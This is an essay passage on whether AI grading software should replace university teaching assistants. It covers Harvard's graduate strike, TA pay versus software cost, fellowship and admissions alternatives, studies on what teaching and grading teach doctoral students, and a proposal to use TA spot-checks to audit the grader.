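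The second strike began on 27 October. Ortega Castro (2026) reported in *Harvard, Graduate Student Union Clash Over Picketing and Mediation Amid Strike* that by mid-November the two sides had agreed on nine proposals in over 18 months of talks. The graduate students were still on strike on 20 November, when Gibson (2026) wrote in *Harvard Academic Workers Call Off Strike* that they had accepted mediation.

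Raising TAs' pay may strengthen the case for automation, but only slightly, because software is already much cheaper. Harvard had offered raises of about 16% over the life of the contract. At $20 an hour, a 16% raise would increase the cost of three minutes of a TA's time from $1 to $1.16, while an exchange with KAIST's AI TA cost about 5 cents. TAs who accepted low pay to compete with software on price would lose income and probably still lose the work.

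### Fortnow's question

In November 2025 Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, asked how anyone can argue for "the same TA support at the levels we had back in 2016" when budgets are tight at many universities. He accepts that TA work trains future academics and that the posts fund students in the humanities and social sciences, where grants are scarce.

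One possible response is that the 2016 level of TA staffing did not reflect what students needed. Universities had long set TA numbers partly by how many graduate students they wanted to support and how much teaching professors could avoid. Today, Stanford's TA hours per probability student are more than twice the comparable figure for San Diego. A department that was short of TAs in 2016 could use AI to catch up without cutting anything. This is a good objection to a blanket cut, but a department with plenty of TAs would still have to decide whether to cut.

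A more direct reply is to pay graduate students through fellowships. If a university wants more historians, it could fund them to study history without creating unnecessary grading work or claiming that undergraduates need their help. The graduate students would also have more time for research.

Replacing lost TA pay with fellowships would save the university nothing. In the course with eight TAs, cutting three posts at Boston University's minimum stipend would save $135,000 a year, but if the same three students receive that money as fellowships, the university pays both them and the software company. Undergraduates and their parents can see why their fees should pay for a TA, but may not see why they should pay for a graduate student's dissertation. The full cost of supporting a student is also larger than the stipend. Harvard says that it gives every PhD student over $425,000 in support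 across five years, or about $85,000 a year, although that includes tuition grants, which the university largely pays to itself. Students on fellowships may also fall outside the union, and would then lose their bargaining power.

The opposite response is to admit fewer doctoral students. If a programme took in ten people a year partly because it needed ten graders, and software now does the grading, it may be fairer to take six than to train ten for academic jobs that don't exist. By a rough calculation, if every field lost three in eight TA posts and found no other funding, mathematics would lose about 24% of its doctoral places (63.1% × ⅜), the humanities 15% and engineering 4%. The size of each cut would depend on how much the field had relied on TA posts to fund its students, which has little to do with how many mathematicians or historians a country needs.

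Smaller programmes would also be hard to rebuild. A department that admits two students a year can't fill a graduate seminar, and when its professors retire, it may not find replacements willing to work without one. If the software later proved worse than expected, the university would have no TAs to rehire.

The reply that best fits the history of the TA position is that teaching is part of a graduate student's training. This argument holds even if undergraduates don't need the help, but only if TAs learn much from the work.

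### What graduate students learn from teaching

In a 2011 study in *Science*, David Feldon and colleagues tested whether teaching improves graduate students' research skills. Early-stage graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics wrote a research proposal at the start of an academic year and another at the end. Some only did research, while others also taught. The researchers scored the proposals and adjusted for initial differences. The students who also taught improved more at forming testable hypotheses and designing valid experiments.

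The result is surprising because many supervisors see teaching as time away from the laboratory. A plausible explanation is that a TA who helps beginners design experiments has to practise the same skill many times and spot faults in other people's designs. But Feldon and colleagues did not assign students to teach at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The study also assessed written proposals over a single year, not the students' later research.

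In 2018 Erin Shortlidge and Sarah Eddy surveyed life sciences doctoral students across the United States about their training in research-based teaching methods. Students who had spent more time on that training were no less confident as researchers and had published no fewer papers. This supports the claim that learning to teach need not hold back research, but it can't show that learning to teach helps research, since energetic students may do more of both.

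Neither study separated grading from the rest of teaching. If the benefit comes from guiding students through an investigation, a TA could stop grading entirely and still get it. But grading may have its own benefit. In a 2009 experiment by Kristi Lundstrom and Wendy Baker, students of English as a second language who only reviewed other people's essays improved their own writing more than students who only received comments. The participants were not doctoral students, but finding flaws in an argument takes much the same skill.

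TAs also learn from grading what their students don't understand. A TA who has read 50 wrong answers about sample variance on Wednesday knows what to explain in Thursday's section. Software can summarise common mistakes, perhaps more completely than a TA would, but a TA who reads only the summary gets less practice at recognising a mistake when a student makes it aloud. The loss could grow over time, because TAs who become instructors of record will have to judge whether a machine's grade is fair, and they will find that difficult if they have never graded.

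None of this justifies having each TA grade 75 scripts, as happens when eight TAs split 600. A TA probably learns much more from the first 20 than from the last 20, when they are tired and the answers look familiar. The training argument therefore supports giving TAs some grading, chosen for what it teaches, and having an instructor discuss the difficult cases with them. Yale requires two terms of teaching for its public health doctorates, which is closer to this idea than five years of marking would be.

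A department could combine the training with the checks its grading software already needs. In a class with 600 scripts and eight TAs, a 20% random sample would give each TA 15 scripts. The TAs could grade these without seeing the machine's marks, then meet the instructor to settle the disagreements. At 15 minutes a script, each TA would grade for under four hours instead of nearly 19, and the department would get an independent test of its grader. That is enough grading to learn from, but the total of 30 hours is too little to justify eight posts.
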